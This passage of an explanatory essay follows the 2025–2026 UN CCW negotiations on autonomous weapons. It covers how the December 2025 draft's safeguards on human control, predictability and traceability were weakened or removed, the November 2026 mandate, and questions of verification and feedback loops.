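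The consensus rule favours governments that would be content with no agreement, because near a deadline the others have to choose between a weaker text and nothing. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, opens with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a government that accepted a sentence in December could still strike it out in September.

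The draft came from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which CCW members set up to work on autonomous weapons. The United Nations' machine transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, reading out the group's mandate at the start of the last session. The group had to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning it had to list what an agreement might contain without deciding whether it would be binding.

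### From the December draft to the September report

The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The report is weaker than the December draft on most of the points that matter for feedback and control:

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" | "Control and human judgment", which people may exercise directly or indirectly |
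| Foreseeable effects | No use of a weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires | No such ban |
| Testing | Tests should include "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments" | People must be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects, but technical details of testing are left for later talks |
| Time, area and scale | Limits on target types, duration, area and "the number of engagements" | No limit on the number of engagements |
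| Self-learning | No significant change to mission parameters without a person, "including through real-time machine learning" | No such clause |
| Later modifications | Legal review of changes that significantly affect targeting or effects | No such clause |

Delegates argued over the new word order in the first row. *Human* now describes only the judgment, and Portugal and Pakistan objected that a machine might then do the controlling, according to Hankyoreh21's *AI Weapons With a Lower Bar for "Human Control"* (2026, in Korean). The magazine attributes the change to the United States and others. A year earlier, Pakistan had explained that judgment means deciding, for example, whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, while control means being able to act on those decisions by starting, stopping or changing an attack.

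A draft from June 2026 had gone further than the December one, requiring states to be able to sufficiently predict, rely on, trace and explain what their weapons do. Russia, India and Israel complained that terms such as "traceable" and "explainable" were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham replied that engineers already use them, and offered definitions. Traceability, for example, would mean recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Turkey said that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it. None of the four terms is in the final report.

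Pakistan had the stronger argument in that exchange, because the June draft asked only for sufficient predictability. Brazil later overstated its case by saying that every earlier version had referred to reliability and predictability, since the December draft contains neither word.

The dispute over the clause on foreseeable effects was closer. Israel wanted to keep "limited" and delete "anticipated". It argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to estimate harm from the information available before an attack, not foresight of everything a weapon will do. The United States called the clause redundant because another clause already required lawful use. Austria replied that the clause fully reflected existing law and had long been in the drafts without any delegation objecting.

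Israel's wording is closer to that of the main treaty on the subject, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects "cannot be limited" as the Protocol requires and does not mention anticipation. But it is hard to limit an effect that nobody has anticipated. In the earlier bulldozer example, the commander's same-day survey would probably satisfy Israel's version. The deleted wording would have given a lawyer more reason to ask whether anyone could foresee what a two-hour search would encounter in a valley that the army was also bombing.

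### Who removed the clauses?

Much of the cutting happened on the last day. Xinhua's *US and Russia Reported to Have Weakened Safety Clauses in UN Talks on AI Weapons* (2026, in Chinese) summarises a Washington Post investigation that drew on documents and three people familiar with the talks. American and Russian diplomats made large changes in a closed meeting, after the UN had turned off its cameras and civil society observers had left. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. The diplomats removed language on predictability, reliability and ethics, and a requirement for people to review AI-selected targets, as IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also reports.

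Xinhua notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons contains several provisions similar to the deleted ones. American officials may therefore have objected less to the safeguards than to accepting them in an international text, which they could not revise alone.

Delegates described the result differently a week later, at a meeting to prepare for the November conference. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of that meeting, Norway's delegate says that some measures had not reached "sufficient maturity". Austria's delegate complains that a few delegations brought fundamental changes "at last minute". Germany's delegate calls the text "an excellent result", given how easily the talks could have failed.

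The report still affirms that control and human judgment are needed to comply with the law, that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, and that states should reduce bias. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegates to preserve the draft's paragraph on human control, including oversight by a "responsible chain of command". According to Norway, the final version lists only some of the relevant measures. Hankyoreh21 does not count the limits on duration and area among the losses, so these may have survived in some form.

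Two statements made just before the report was adopted affect how much it will achieve. In a United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair explains that a weapon counts as autonomous based on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon fits the description if people choose only a category of target and the weapon decides which objects in it to attack, but it may not if people choose a particular enemy formation. A Harpy searching for radars would therefore seem to qualify, provided its attack results in loss of life.

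Turkey then stated for the record that the report creates no new legal obligations, that the phrase "control and human judgment" sets no new standard, and that the text should not be read as requiring constant human control. It added that states do not have to share source code or training data.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE's report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which had to decide what to do next. By then support for a treaty was broad. In September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, and a year later more than 70 had, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Halfway through the November conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots put support for a binding instrument at 98 states in *98 States support a legally binding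 instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 are CCW members, they make up 77% of the membership, enough to win almost any vote.

However, the conference does not vote. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the main proposal was weakened. At the start of the week, it was a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a clear majority supported it. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed words. On Friday it became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. Overnight it became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements, and then, at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, a plan to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions".

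Russia reportedly objected to both of those phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The adopted mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold criticizes the outcome, but other accounts agree on its main features. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition. The experts will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be binding, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *No Agreement to Start Negotiating Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026, in Japanese).

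The postponed decision on legal status matters more than the change of verb, because experts can write a complete set of rules whether they call it negotiating or elaborating. A state can now take part in the drafting for two years and then block the step that would make the rules binding. Even then, supporters of a treaty could take the finished draft to another forum.

### Is existing law enough?

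All of these governments accept that international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether it needs new rules.

Russia's delegate told the September meeting that there were no convincing arguments for new restrictions. Russia argued that autonomous weapons could make it easier to comply with the law and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. Turkey also opposes a binding instrument and wants any document to remain a record of what states agree on.

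The American delegate said that the group needed more time to explain how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new review. The United States proposed a mandate of several years, subgroups on particular legal and technical issues, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. By November the country was proposing a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026).

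Treaty supporters reply that general rules leave too much to each army's interpretation. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches", and New Zealand said a binding instrument would set common standards and last longer than political promises. Mexico argued another round of discussion would only repeat the last one. Panama proposed that the group meet for at most five days if it got the same kind of mandate again.

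This argument is strongest where the law depends on a commander's expectations. The law forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive, but it does not specify how long a survey stays valid or how many trials a commander needs before relying on a weapon. So two armies could apply the same rule in good faith and accept very different risks. The American delegate was therefore right that this technical work is necessary, but that does not mean the result should be voluntary.

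China's position is less clear. Its delegate said in September that China supports the continued development of rules and wanted a next mandate that everyone could accept. China has also proposed a narrow ban. Its 2022 working paper described unacceptable weapons by five features, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that they learn from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. If the ban covers only weapons with all five features, adding an off switch would exempt a weapon. In a 2025 dispute over scope, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons, while most states wanted to delete it, according to SIPRI.

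European states disagree more about tactics than aims. Austria, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland wanted the conference to start negotiations. Norway and Switzerland were willing to combine binding rules with guidelines. France said it could support negotiations but would work towards any mandate everyone could accept. In its statement, Britain stressed the need to preserve the consensus and did not call for a treaty.

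### A treaty without the major powers

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, and Løvold thinks serious supporters now must. The Mine Ban Treaty is one precedent. After the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines, a group of states negotiated that treaty elsewhere and opened it for signature in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined it.

Singapore's delegate argued against this course, saying that a binding treaty might be the "gold standard" but would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building the weapons stayed out. South Africa wants a treaty, but it also cautioned against moving the talks because rival forums could deepen the divisions. Both sides can find support in the landmine treaty. It led many countries to destroy their stocks of mines, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since withdrawn, citing the threat from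 Russia, which is not bound by it.

A treaty without the major powers would not limit how their automated forces respond to those of a member state. It would do more to protect civilians in wars between its members, and might make some weapons harder to export.

The UN General Assembly is the most likely alternative forum, since it decides by majority. In December 2023 it voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to ask the Secretary-General for a report on autonomous weapons. A year later it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that led to consultations in New York. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee passed a further resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia opposed all three resolutions, while the United States supported the first two and opposed the third. The resolutions are not binding, and states did not commit to signing a treaty by supporting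 them.

### The Red Cross's proposed ban

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed the rule that bears most directly on unpredictability, a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used in such a way that their effects cannot be "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". It also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people, and limiting the rest by type of target, duration, area, number of attacks and situation of use. People would have to be able to supervise these weapons and intervene in time.

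The phrase "or used" makes the test depend on the surroundings as well as the machine. An anti-ship weapon might pass in the open sea but fail in a busy strait. A military would also have to repeat the test when conditions changed.

The word "sufficiently" is open to interpretation. A commander may be able to predict that a weapon will attack between three and five vehicles in a valley but not which ones. Some lawyers would accept this level of prediction if only tanks were present, while others would want to know about each vehicle. A treaty could reduce the disagreement by setting minimum requirements, such as a maximum age for the survey or a maximum failure rate in trials that resemble the intended use.

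At the September meeting, the ICRC said that a ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support among states, although the final report omits the ban. The ICRC called the report a "missed opportunity" because it repeats general principles where developers and commanders need specific guidance, but also said the report was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### Talks on decision-support systems

The CCW talks do not cover software that only recommends targets, such as Maven or Lavender, even though people may follow its advice after a few seconds' thought. States discuss these systems in wider talks on military AI, where they have agreed on principles but no binding rules.

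The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits began in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In February 2026 only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed its text, and the United States and China were not among them. The UN General Assembly began a separate process in December 2024 with a resolution on AI in the military domain, which asked states for their views.

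UNIDIR's 2025 study of military AI recommended that states develop common principles and confidence-building measures through the UN, and that each government set its own rules on data, training and the management of a system throughout its life. The study's recommendations address data loops more directly than the other proposals do, because rules on data could require a military to record where its training examples came from. But the recommendations are voluntary, and a military that follows them doesn't have to show anyone the results.

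The American and Chinese statements of November 2026 could also cover decision support, since they concern military decisions in general. Voice of America reported that month that the agreement Bessent described, on human involvement in major operations, did not appear in any written statement after the talks. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), China's own account said AI should remain "always under human control". Neither formula specifies what the person must know or how much time they must have, so a general who approves a list of 400 targets in ten minutes would arguably satisfy both.

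### Would these rules reach feedback loops?

The September report would do little about loops that run through data, because it covers only autonomous weapons and most of the known concerns about skewed records involve decision support. Even the December draft's ban on unsupervised changes through real-time learning would not cover an autonomous weapon that developers retrain every month on records of its own strikes, because people carry out the retraining between missions. The draft's clause on reviewing modifications would cover it, but the group dropped that clause. Neither provision would affect the drone that keeps returning to the first district, because its software never changes. A rule for that problem would have to require independent data.

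Humanitarian law protects people from unlawful attacks, but it doesn't prevent lawful ones from escalating. If two navies' automated systems fire only at each other's warships, with no civilians nearby, every shot might be legal while the exchange grows into a war. The ICRC's ban might cover a system that fires back automatically, since its owner cannot predict how the enemy's secret software will respond. But a government could answer that a weapon's "effects" are the damage it does, and that the enemy's reply is a separate act. The deleted limit on the number of engagements would have been more useful here, because it would apply whatever the enemy did.

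To address inattentive supervision, the December draft called for understandable displays, training in what a weapon can and cannot do, and measures against automation bias. These are sensible, but the draft asked for the measures against automation bias only "as much as possible" and set no minimum time or information for a decision. The report's description of autonomous weapons also gives manufacturers an incentive to add an approval button, which could exempt a weapon from the rules even if operators almost never refuse. The chair's reading limits this loophole, because a weapon that also has an automatic mode can still attack alone and so remains covered. A weapon that always needs approval would still be exempt.

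### Could anyone verify compliance?

Inspectors can check limits built into hardware fairly easily, but most of the proposed rules concern software, training or the quality of a decision. From the ground, an attack by a remotely piloted drone may look exactly like one by an autonomous drone, which is partly why nobody could establish whether Libyan forces used the Kargu-2 autonomously.

The December draft required states to have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents that might have broken the law, with no outside inspection. Turkey's statement about source code and training data suggests that governments would resist more intrusive checks. They have a military reason as well as a commercial one, since an inspector who learns how a weapon recognises tanks could tell an enemy how to fool it.

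Deleting the traceability clause may matter more than the other deletions for detecting nominal human control. If a military had to log every recommendation, the time an operator spent on it and the decision, investigators could look for such evidence without seeing any source code. A month with 2,000 approvals, three refusals and a typical review of six seconds would be strong evidence that control was nominal. Moon A-young of the South Korean peace group PEACEMOMO, who watched the August and September sessions in Geneva, told Hankyoreh21 that the deletion leaves less basis for tracing what went wrong after an accident.

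A government could still falsify its logs. One partial remedy is to deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's log with a neutral body. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file that reveals nothing useful about its contents. Any later change to the file would produce a different code, so investigators could detect a log rewritten after an accident, though not one that was false from the start. They would still need the government's permission to read the logs.

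A rule can be useful even when verification is weak. States adopted the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons although it has no inspection system. But armies gave up little by renouncing those weapons, which offered limited military advantages. A limit on automatic fire, by contrast, could take away a ship's chance to shoot first, and a government that suspects its rival of cheating has a strong reason to cheat too.
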